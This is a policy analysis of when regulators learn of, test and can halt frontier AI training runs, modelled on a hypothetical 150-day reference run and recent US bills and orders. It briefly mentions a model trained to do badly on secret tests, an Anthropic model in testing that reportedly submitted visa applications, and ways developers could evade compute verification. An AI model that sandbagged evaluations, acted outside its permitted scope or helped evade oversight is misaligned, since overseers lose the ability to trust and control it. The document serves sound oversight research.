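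This design is better for catching gradual change because it doesn't depend on a run, a release or a request. Its weakness is that the blueprint doesn't define a "material" change. A company whose agents take over slightly more work each week might never notice a material change, and so would report only quarterly. A numerical trigger would help, such as a rise of ten percentage points in the share of work done autonomously since the last filing. Computation is also an imperfect measure of automation, since better agents can take over more of the thinking without using more chips.

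The plan was still under discussion in late October, when *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a disclosure framework from the same group. A federal task force was then working out how the government should deal with developers.

### Early detection against burden and false alarms

Early detection is most useful when other people need time to prepare. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* points out that governments and companies need lead time to coordinate and develop countermeasures against a dangerous new ability. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself. According to CSIS, this led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. If a test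 on day 47 revealed such an ability in the reference model, software makers could have up to 133 days before release to start fixing flaws, compared with 30 if nobody tested until day 150.

The cost depends mainly on how thorough the tests are. If an automated set of tests occupies 1,000 chips for three days, five rounds cost between $0.5 million and $1.1 million at the reference run's chip prices, or about 0.2% of the cost of pre-training. Tests can find abilities that would otherwise stay hidden if the developer first gives each checkpoint a tenth of the planned post-training, but that takes the whole cluster six days per round. Five rounds then cost between $108 million and $216 million, a third of the cost of pre-training. It makes sense to run light tests at most milestones and one thorough test late in pre-training, or sooner if a light test gives cause for concern.

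A regulator's workload depends on the threshold. The chairs who drafted the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. When the Code was new, interface, a European think tank, counted about 33 such models. A doubling rule requires fewer reports for smaller runs, with one for a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and five for the reference run. If the first report were due at 10^26 FLOP, the reference run would require only two, on days 29 and 59.

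The burden of false alarms is harder to estimate. If there were 60 large runs a year with five tests each, and each test wrongly signaled danger 5% of the time, the regulator would get about 15 false alarms a year. If only one of the 60 runs were dangerous, nearly all the alarms would be false. Checking every alarm with a second, independent test would cut the false ones to less than one a year. That estimate is optimistic, because two tests of the same ability often share a flaw.

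The response to an alarm matters as much as the number of alarms. Leaving the reference cluster idle costs between $3.6 million and $7.2 million a day, while another round of light tests costs at most about $0.2 million. Developers who expect every bad result to end in a pause will also look less hard for bad results. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would help by ruling out penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, though the findings could still lead to tighter reporting duties. For most alarms, it is sensible to retest first while training continues, and to order a stop only if the results hold up.

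## Reporting after training ends

Once training is over, a developer can report what it has built instead of what it expects to build. It has measured the total computation, and outsiders can test the finished model. The reference run ends on day 150, so a report made then has a lead time of minus 150 days. American policy in 2026 concentrates on the weeks between the end of training and the model's release.

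### What a regulator can still do on day 150

Between day 150 and day 180, a regulator can test the reference model and influence how the developer releases it. The developer might add safeguards against misuse, or let software makers use the model first to fix flaws before criminals find them. These measures work best against harm by the model's users, but they hardly work if the developer publishes the parameters, because nobody can recall the copies.

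A final report also helps a regulator check earlier declarations by comparing the final totals for pre-training and post-training with the start notice and the chip records. If the developer kept its checkpoints, inspectors could also use a method that researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. They would repeat a short stretch of training between two saved copies of the model and see whether they got nearly the same parameters as the later copy. Repeating one hour of the reference run would cost $150,000 to $300,000. If the figures don't match, the regulator can impose a fine, which may deter other developers but does nothing about the model that already exists.

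A late report also can't stop anyone from copying or stealing the model. A thief with a 10-gigabit connection could copy the reference model's 2 terabytes of parameters in about 27 minutes. Checkpoints from late in training are almost as valuable and exist weeks before day 150.

Reporting after training ends also cannot prevent internal use. A model with a trillion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 FLOP to generate one token. At 10% utilisation, the reference cluster could generate about 5 million tokens per second, enough for 100,000 copies of the model each generating 50 tokens per second. A company would probably not give its own staff the whole cluster, but a tenth of it could still run 10,000 copies for the month before release. If those copies do useful research, they could be improving the next model before anyone outside the company knows about this one.

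A model can affect outsiders during this period too. An Anthropic model still in testing had submitted visa applications by October 2026, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

### Testing agreements and the June order

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of CAISI's voluntary testing agreements in 2024. In the spring of 2026 the Commerce Department added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI can evaluate models before and after their public release and do related research. Axios reports no term that guarantees CAISI a minimum amount of time with a model.

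President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but disliked "certain aspects" of it, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). One draft reportedly had a 90-day review window, but this report's only source for that figure is a news aggregator, *Trump Orders Voluntary 30-Day Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (Particle, 2026).

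The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) required officials to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", help choose the trusted partners who get early access to it, and give the government access up to 30 days before those partners.

The 30 days are counted back from the day partners get the model, which may be well before the public release date that news reports often use. Suppose the developer of the reference run gives partners the model on day 166, two weeks before the public release. The government then has the finished model for only 16 days before the partners do. To give the government the full 30 days, the developer would have to hand over an unfinished version on day 136 or postpone the partners' access. The 30 days are also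 a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should leave room for the access period.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks rather than a compute threshold. As worded, the order would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but ordinary at hacking. The test also can't be run until there is a model to test, whereas a developer can forecast FLOP before day 0. Developers can ask about models still under development, so the government may hear of some before day 150, but only if the developer chooses to ask.

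### The unpublished framework

The White House said in August that it had finished the framework on time. The framework was supposed to set the rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property for government access, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials went through it with companies on August 4 and did not plan to publish it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, as Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. There may be good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them. It is harder to see why the procedure has to be secret. Companies outside the process can't plan for it, and outsiders can't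 tell whether a developer followed it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, outsiders also don't know who the trusted partners are or whether they include foreign governments.

### Does a release now need approval?

The June order is formally voluntary. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, the White House denied that it was conducting oversight of AI models, saying that oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

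In June, however, the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect took them off the market. It worked with the company on their security before they became available again. Forlini also reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. By December, Hashim and colleagues were describing a bill to require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" the administration's current approach.

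The largest American developers probably can't release a frontier model now if the government seriously objects. This arrangement falls short of a licensing system because it has no published criteria, no deadline for a decision and no known way to appeal. The evidence that the government can block a release is thin. Only the Anthropic case involved coercion, and it concerned models that were already on the market. OpenAI and Google cooperated, so it's unclear what would have happened if they had refused.

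### The Super Intelligence Force and notice of training

The White House's AI task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, follows up on a voluntary accord that the president and AI executives signed on September 29. The accord covers independent audits and protection against models accessing systems they shouldn't, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

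In December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that by December 31 each would set up a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. These commitments, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, don't include telling the government that a training run is planned, has begun or has ended. An auditor might come across training plans, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

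The task force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, and Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is building a system for reporting breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new rules at its first official meeting. It adopted its charter at that meeting, on October 15, so its 120 days run until about February 12, 2027. It could still ask for notice of training, but it seems not to have done so yet.

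### What the bills would require at release

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later substantial modifications. The developer of the reference run would therefore be covered from day 0. But according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, its report on the model would be due only "before or when deploying" it, which is day 180 for the reference run. The report must describe the model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security.

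Larger developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must also register with a new official in the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The reference run's developer would very likely meet the spending threshold. Even if pre-training cost only $320 million, the lowest estimate, and final runs took the highest share of research computing that Denain and Wu found, the developer would have spent about $1.4 billion on research computing. The government would know from the register who trains frontier models, but the summary does not mention notice of individual runs.

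Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire a licensed independent verification organization, a private body that continuously assesses how well they control catastrophic risk. The organization can see their unredacted records at any time, so it could learn of a run long before day 150. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then use the bill's emergency powers.

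The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), covers dangers that arise before a model is released. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and large developers must report such risks from internal use, as well as any theft of the parameters. The June discussion draft behind the bill gave developers 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Even 24 hours is much longer than the 27 minutes the theft might take, but a prompt report could still help the government warn others.

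Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the July bill let the developer of a seriously dangerous model decide whether to release it. The group also pointed out that the bill would have overridden state laws immediately, while the market for private verification would take years to develop. This second objection seems to have had an effect, since the revised version, which Trahan now sponsors without Obernolte, no longer overrides stronger state laws. It still has no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills.

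Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, would answer the first objection by requiring approval before an advanced model is released. Independent verification organizations would assess the model. In September, Schiff had argued for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). By Hashim and colleagues' description, a company could still finish the reference model and use it internally before approval.

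Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act would have the government itself test models before internal use. The table shows what each arrangement would mean for the reference model.

| Arrangement | Binding? | When outsiders get a report or access | Can the developer release if nobody has approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | no | before release, with no known minimum time | yes |
| June 2026 order | no | up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | formally yes |
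| FRONTIER Act, July text | if enacted | day 180; for the largest companies, assessors can see records at any time | yes, unless an emergency order forbids it |
| MONITOR Act | if enacted | before day 180 | no |
| SAFE AI Act | if enacted | before staff use the model, about day 150 | yes, unless the government blocks it |

### Whether 30 days is enough

Neither the government nor the companies seem to have published how long testers had with the 2026 models, so the evidence comes from older models. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that people had six months to test GPT-4 before its release, while some testers of OpenAI's newer models got only days. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a 30-day test would have missed them.

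Evaluators have also warned readers that they had limited time for testing. METR tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025 in what it called "a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolding, and it expected that more effort would get better performance out of the model. The American and British AI safety institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. They called their findings preliminary because their time and resources were limited.

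Testers have since automated much of their work, so they can probably do more in a month now than they could with GPT-4. Thirty days of access is also much more useful if evaluators have had earlier notice, because they can prepare. If they first heard of the reference model on day 150 and needed four weeks to set up their tests, they would have two days left for testing. Notice on day 17 would let them finish setting up beforehand and test for the whole month.

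Rare failures need many trials. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less often than some rate *p*, testers need about

number of trials without a failure = 3 / p

Testers need 300,000 trials for a rate of one in 100,000. If each trial takes an hour and 500 run at once, the test lasts 25 days. Running 5,000 at once would shorten it to two and a half days, so the computing power a developer gives testers can matter as much as the number of days.

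Testers also find flaws that need fixing. If the developer fixes a flaw in the reference model on day 170, testers have ten days to check the new version before release. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that companies often tested earlier checkpoints, not the models they released. A rule could require new tests after certain changes, but any such rule would make it harder to finish testing in 30 days.

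Staffing should be less of a problem. If five companies each released six covered models a year, about two or three would be under review at any time. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might work faster and more independently than a new private industry. But releases tend to cluster because companies respond to each other, so the office would need spare staff for busy months.

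Critics of fixed deadlines worry most about what happens when the evaluator misses one. Under the June order, the developer can then release the model, as under any rule that treats silence as consent. The developer can also gain by cooperating slowly, such as by sending documents late or giving testers an account that keeps hitting usage limits. Starting the 30 days when testers have working access would remove much of that advantage.

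Faster clusters make the results of a 30-day test go out of date sooner, because training gets shorter and the test doesn't. If the reference run took only 15 days, as it might on a million chips, the same cluster could train two more models by the time testers had finished with the first.

### The gap between training and the first report

Developers rarely publish when training ended, and even more rarely when staff first used the model. For GPT-4, however, OpenAI wrote that training finished in August 2022. It released the model, along with its first public report on it, on March 14, 2023, 195 to 225 days later. OpenAI kept improving the model in the meantime, so this gap is better compared with the reference run's 90 days between the end of pre-training and release than with its 30 days of testing and internal use. Some outsiders saw the model before its release. Bill Gates later described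 watching it answer biology exam questions in September 2022.

For 2026, only outside guesses are available. Shankar infers that one Anthropic pre-training run ended around December 2025 and that the company was still releasing new models based on it in August 2026. If so, about eight months passed between the end of pre-training and the latest of those releases. We can learn little about internal use from this gap, because a base model in December and the product customers get in August can differ greatly in ability.

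The first report can come after the release. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a summary of the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. A reporting duty tied to release should define release to include previews. Otherwise a developer could postpone the report by calling the model experimental.

As training gets faster, internal use takes up a larger share of the time before the public learns of a model. In the reference run, staff have the finished model for 30 of the 180 days between the start of training and release. If training takes 15 days and testing still takes 30, they have it for two-thirds of the time. A rule could cover most of this period by requiring a report before first internal use, which is when the SAFE draft would require a test. The rule would have to define internal use carefully, since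 developers need to run a model to test it, and staff may already be using checkpoints during training.

### The case for reporting late

The best argument for a late report is that it is more accurate, because it contains measurements instead of forecasts. Regulators can then focus on models that tests show to be dangerous, instead of every large run.

Reporting after training also means less work for developers. If a rule requires notice before training, a developer that plans three runs, cancels one and postpones another has to notify the regulator of all three and then correct two of the notices. If the rule requires a report only after training, the developer files one, for the model it completed. It has to gather most of the contents anyway to test the model and explain it to customers. The order's critics in industry would have little reason to object to this paperwork, but they might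 well object to waiting for the regulator's answer.

Late reports also expose less of a company's plans. Under the proposed American rule, a competitor that obtained the quarterly notice from day −137 would have had 317 days to respond before the reference model's release. A leak on day 150 would give it 30 days, and by then the developer would have spent the money and finished the model. However, a leak of the final report could do more damage in another way, since the report may describe methods that worked, and the regulator might also hold a copy of the model.

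These advantages are large if most of the danger comes from customers and criminals using a released model, because testing on day 150 still comes before the harm. They are much smaller if the danger is theft, or a model that acts on its own inside the company, because harm can then begin with a checkpoint saved during training. A regulator that requires notice before or during training still has little reason to give up the final report, because it is a small burden on the developer and the only one of these reports that describes the finished model.

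## How long a regulator needs to inspect or halt a run

Early notice can help stop a training run only if the regulator acts before the run ends. Training can stop within minutes, so most of the response time goes to reading, checking and legal procedure. No government seems to have halted a frontier training run yet, so the evidence on timing comes from current bills and regulators of aircraft, reactors, medicines and websites.

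### From the notice to the halt

The regulator has to get the notice to someone who can judge it. Experts then review the technical details, and inspectors may need to visit the data centre. If they find that the run is dangerous or breaks a rule, officials have to issue an order and the developer has to obey it. The last three columns of the table are rough estimates, in days, for an AI regulator that already has trained staff and the power to stop a run.

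| Step | Example from another field | Fast | Ordinary | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | American nuclear plants report an emergency within an hour | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Technical review | the FDA has 30 days to review a first human trial | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Site access | American workplace inspectors visit an imminent danger the same day or the next | 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Finding | the FDA aims to classify a drug factory within 90 days of inspecting it | 1 | 7 | 60 |
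| Legal order | an American mine inspector can order miners out on the spot | 1 | 4 | 30 |
| Compliance | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy about a day after an order in 2023 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 7 | 30 | 140 |

Real cases vary at least as much as these totals. On January 5, 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the Federal Aviation Administration grounded planes with the same panel the next day. In March 2019, the agency grounded the 737 MAX 8 three days after its second crash and 135 days after its first. Italy's data protection authority questioned the Chinese AI company DeepSeek on January 28, 2025, and ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data two days later.

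The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how slow a regulator can be. In August 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked reactor operators about a kind of cracking that could affect reactor vessel lids. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by the end of December, but the commission let the plant run until February 16, 2002, 197 days after the first question. Workers soon found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid.

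A dangerous training run would probably resemble the Davis-Besse case more than a plane crash. Regulators can act urgently more easily after a crash, because the harm has already happened in public. With a training run, the regulator would have test results that the developer's experts could dispute, and stopping the run would cost millions of dollars a day.

Current bills allow a good deal of time for ordinary disagreements. Under the July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the private verifier that a very large developer must hire has seven days to tell the government and the developer if it concludes that an earlier favorable assessment no longer holds. The developer then has up to 21 days to send the government its response, along with the verifier's opinion of it. By then 28 days have passed, almost a third of the reference run's pre-training, and nobody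 has ordered anything. (The bill has a faster route for imminent dangers.)

The steps can overlap. Inspectors can arrange access while experts are still reading, and evaluators who already work inside the company don't need to arrange it. Early notice helps with this kind of preparation.

### When a halt comes in time

Let *n* be the day of the notice, counted from the start of training and negative before it. Let *R* be the response time and *D* the length of the run, both in days. A halt comes before completion only if

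n + R < D

and, if the cluster works at a steady rate, the share of training done by then is

(n + R) / D

Here *D* covers only pre-training, which takes 90 days for the reference run. With the ordinary response time of 30 days, a notice 60 days ahead lets the regulator act on day −30, before training starts. If the notice comes on day 0, the regulator can stop the run on day 30, with 33% of the training done. If it comes on day 17, the European deadline for a developer that reports only when the run crosses 10^25 FLOP, the regulator can stop the run on day 47, with 52% done.

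On a million chips, *D* is nine days, so the regulator can stop the run in time only if it gets notice before the start. If notice came on day 0, the order would come three weeks after pre-training had ended. The regulator needs notice more than 21 days before the start to stop the run before it finishes, and at least 30 days before to prevent it from starting. A 30-day waiting period would be just long enough for an ordinary response.

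Halting a run before it finishes can still be too late, because the developer keeps the checkpoint. In the reference run, a halt on day 30 leaves a checkpoint that took 10^26 FLOP to train. A regulator that believes danger begins at 10^26 FLOP has to replace *D* with 29 days, the time the run takes to reach that level. If the regulator needs 30 days to act, a notice on day 0 comes one day too late.

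The deadline can also be later. If the regulator wants to stop the run before the finished model exists, *D* is 150 days for the reference run, and a 30-day response works if notice arrives before day 120. A halt that late would still prevent the rest of post-training, but the base model would be complete, and another developer with a copy could do the post-training.

### When the response time varies

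A single value of *R* hides the difference between a two-day response and a seven-month one. Suppose that one case in seven is contested and takes 140 days, and the others take 30. The mean is then about 46 days. A simple way to allow for the spread is to let *R* follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 45 days, in which short responses are common and very long ones rare. Then

chance of halting in time = 1 − exp(−(D − n) / 45)

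as long as the notice comes before the run ends. If it comes later, the chance is zero.

For the 90-day run, the chance is 96% with notice 60 days ahead, 86% with notice on day 0 and 80% with notice on day 17. For the nine-day run, the figures are 78%, 18% and zero. The inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how long it takes to halt a training run, and the exponential curve was chosen for convenience, so other assumptions are worth trying.

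| Assumed response time | 90-day run: 60 days ahead | 90-day run: day 0 | 90-day run: day 17 | 9-day run: 60 days ahead | 9-day run: day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 15 days | over 99% | over 99% | 99% | 99% | 45% |
| Mean 45 days | 96% | 86% | 80% | 78% | 18% |
| Mean 90 days | 81% | 63% | 56% | 54% | 10% |
| Mean 45 days, never under 7 | 98% | 89% | 82% | 80% | 5% |
| Mean 45 days, a quarter of cases very slow | 91% | 86% | 85% | 84% | 46% |

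The last row assumes that three-quarters of cases take 10 days on average and the rest take 150. When the mean is 45 days, a notice on day 0 of the 90-day run gives the regulator an 86 to 89% chance of acting in time, so the shape of the distribution hardly matters. For the nine-day run, the same notice gives a chance of anywhere from 5% to 46%, because the result depends on how often the regulator can act within a week, which is hard to tell from the mean.

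The formula also gives the latest useful day for a notice. If the regulator wants a chance *q* of halting in time, and *M* is its mean response time, it needs the notice by

day D − M × ln(1 / (1 − q))

If a regulator takes 45 days on average to act, it needs notice 135 days before the end of pre-training to have a 95% chance of acting in time. The reference run's developer would have to give notice by day −45, and the nine-day run's developer by day −126, when it has a budget but not yet a design. Cutting the average to 15 days moves these deadlines to day 45 and day −36. A faster regulator can therefore accept much later notices, which contain better information.

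A more basic weakness of the model is that it counts the response time from the day the notice arrives, when a notice of a lawful run gives a regulator no reason to stop it. The reason may come weeks later, for example from a checkpoint test on day 47. If the regulator starts from nothing then, with a mean response time of 45 days, it has a 62% chance of stopping the reference run before day 90. If it has used an earlier notice to prepare its staff, access and legal papers, and this cuts the mean to 15 days, the chance is 94%. An early notice can therefore make a timely halt more likely even when it contains nothing alarming.

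### What inspectors can see only during a run

Some evidence disappears when a run ends. Inspectors who visit the data centre on day 47 can see which chips are working on the run, copy what is in their memory, and measure the traffic between them. They can compare the power use with the declared job, pick a checkpoint without warning, and question engineers about what happened that week. A few months later, the chips will be doing other work, and their memory will hold nothing from the run.

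An inspector can work out after a run how much computation it used and whether the developer changed the plan, using the code, a list of the training data, the cluster's job records and the measured loss at each step. Testers can use saved checkpoints to find out when the model gained a dangerous ability. But records of one run can't rule out a second run on other chips, and a dishonest developer can edit them undetected unless it gave the regulator cryptographic hashes of the files at the time.

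To repeat part of the training, inspectors need both the parameters and the running averages that training software uses to decide how much to adjust each parameter next. Including these averages increases the size of a trillion-parameter model's checkpoint from 2 terabytes to about 14. Ninety daily checkpoints would take up about 1,260 terabytes, which costs around $25,000 a month to store at $20 per terabyte. Requiring developers to keep them for a few years would be cheap. The FRONTIER bill requires verifiers and very large developers to keep assessment reports and the materials behind them for five years, but it probably lets developers delete most checkpoints.

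### Shavit's scheme

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* contains the most influential design for checking runs later. (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model.) Each AI chip's firmware, its built-in software, would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model parameters in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, with its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to match each one to a declared run. They would test each match by repeating short stretches of that run. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could train on chips that inspectors couldn't sample.

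The sample can be surprisingly small. If an undeclared run used a fraction *f* of a company's chips, and inspectors check *k* chips at random, then

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a company owns 500,000 chips and secretly uses 100,000 of them for a copy of the reference run. Checking 11 chips gives a 91% chance of finding at least one that took part. That chance depends on the share of chips the company misused, not on how many it owns. If the secret run used 1% of the chips, inspectors would have to check about 230 for a similar chance.

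This assumes that every chip in the run holds a fingerprint from it, which is less likely when the run is short. If chips record fingerprints at random moments, once every ten days on average, practically all of them will have recorded one during a 90-day run, but only 59% during a nine-day run. If a fifth of the fleet took part in the nine-day run, inspectors would need to check 19 chips for the same confidence. That is still easy, but the timing of collection is a bigger problem. With monthly visits, inspectors might catch the 90-day run with two months to go, but the nine-day run would usually be over before they arrived, so Shavit's scheme is better at deterring short runs than at stopping them.

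Repeating a training step can give a slightly different result even if the developer was honest, because large clusters don't always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors therefore have to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide cheating within that tolerance.

### Which methods are ready

In 2025, Baker and colleagues built on this work, drawing on 18 expert interviews. They describe six largely independent ways to check how a state uses its AI chips, and judge that each could verify compliance on its own if states fully developed it.

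| Method | How it works | Ready? |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | the chip keeps a trustworthy log of its own activity | no; some features exist, but insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | separate devices record the data passing between chips | no; some versions could fit existing clusters |
| Power meters and other sensors | measured use has to add up to the declared jobs, which inspectors partly repeat | no; inspectors also need small clusters that both sides trust |
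| Whistleblower programs | employees can report a violation safely | yes |
| Interviews | inspectors look for inconsistent answers | largely, since inspectors have used them elsewhere |
| National intelligence | agencies spy on chips, data centres and staff | largely |

The methods that depend on people are ready to use, but their effectiveness is uncertain. A whistleblower program fails if everyone who knows about a run is loyal, and a nine-day run on automated systems may need few people. The technical methods would be more conclusive, but a determined state could probably evade them until researchers make substantial progress. For example, researchers still need better ways to detect code and data designed to fool a check that repeats part of the training, and to predict how much power a given job should use. A regulator would need that prediction before treating an unusual electricity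 bill as evidence.

Baker and colleagues set a strict standard because they want methods that work against a state that is trying to cheat. A domestic regulator can accept a lower standard, because it can demand job records under threat of prosecution and doesn't have to suspect the chip factory of helping with the cheating. Ordinary inspections and record-keeping could therefore start now for domestic rules.

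Scher and colleagues also propose starting before better technology is available. Their draft agreement begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, then reduces the need for inspections as tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips become available. It also bans clusters of more than 16 H100-class chips outside monitored facilities. A cluster of 16 would take about two years to reach the agreement's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP. The limit on chips gives inspectors time by making *D* very long, which may be easier than making *R* very short.

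### The power to order a stop

The pause orders in the MIRI treaty drafts would apply to small runs, which can be short. The largest permitted run takes 29 days on 1,000 chips, so an ordinary 30-day response would end after the run had finished. Inspectors who approved the code and stayed on site could skip most of the steps in that response and might need only a day or two.

The July text of the FRONTIER bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Suppose a checkpoint test reveals such a risk on day 47 of the reference run, and the Secretary takes two days to decide.

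| Day | Event under the July text |
|---|---|
| 47 | the verifier determines that the risk is imminent |
| 50 | last day for the verifier to refer the matter to the Secretary (72 hours) |
| 52 | the Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery |
| 62 | last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 92 | last day for a decision, if the developer made its request on day 62 |
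| 97 | the provisional order lapses (45 days) |
| 187 | a final order issued on day 97 lapses (90 days), unless the Secretary renews it |

Training would stop with 58% of the computation done. This is quick for a regulator, largely because the Secretary can act on a preliminary judgment and argue the case afterwards. The Secretary normally has to give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing the order, but can skip that if the risk is too urgent. No court can review the provisional order until the final order is issued, except for constitutional challenges. However, the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to act on a referral, so the two days are a guess.

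The provisional order can lapse before the Secretary issues a final one. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional order is in force, and only after deciding any request for a hearing. If the developer requests a hearing on the tenth day, the last permitted, and the decision takes the full 30 days, the Secretary has five days left to issue the final order. If the decision is a week late, the provisional order lapses and training can resume. The Secretary can't then issue another provisional order without materially different facts. A developer therefore has a reason to wait until the tenth day to request a hearing. Extending the provisional order until the Secretary decides, up to some fixed limit, would fix this.

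The bill also leaves unclear how early in a run the power begins. It covers the developer from day 0, but it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could not stop the reference run before day 29. A court might read the definition more broadly, but extending it to models that a developer expects to exceed the threshold would be an easy way to remove the doubt.

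An order under the bill would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its parameters or outputs, so a developer couldn't resume from the last checkpoint under a new name. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, which is more than the $3.6 million to $7.2 million a day it costs to leave the reference cluster idle. But leaving a million chips idle costs $36 million to $72 million a day, so a developer with four days of training left might find it cheaper to finish the run and pay $40 million. The criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison for a willful violation is probably the better deterrent.

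According to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this would be the only way for any part of the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would have ruled out the export controls the government put on two Anthropic models in June, if such a risk was the reason for them. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan announced a summary of a revised bill on November 19, with the full text to follow. The 72-hour, 45-day and 90-day periods come from the July text and may have changed in the revised bill.

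### Other bills with emergency powers

Sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released a discussion draft on December 2, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. They had earlier promised "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the Secretary of Commerce would get this power almost at once, while most of the act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

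During those 18 months, the Secretary could order a halt but might have few new ways to learn that one was needed. A developer could train and release three models like the one in the reference run in that time. The draft would make more sense if a simple duty to give notice took effect at the same time as the emergency power, since the government needs far less preparation to receive notices than to place evaluators inside companies.

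The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models. If these limits covered the number of chips a developer can use for one run, they would lengthen *D*, as the treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters would. A run that takes nine days on a million chips would take 90 days if the developer could use only 100,000 of them.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed in July, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the director of national intelligence. Preparing for a shutdown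 in advance should help developers comply faster, but consulting two other officials could delay the order.

The two July bills could also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, another law could authorize a restriction on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only if it expressly referred to the Act's emergency section. If Congress passed both bills without adding that reference to the Kill Switch Act, developers could argue that Homeland Security had no power to act in the cases the Kill Switch Act is meant for. A dispute about which department is in charge could easily take a week in an emergency.

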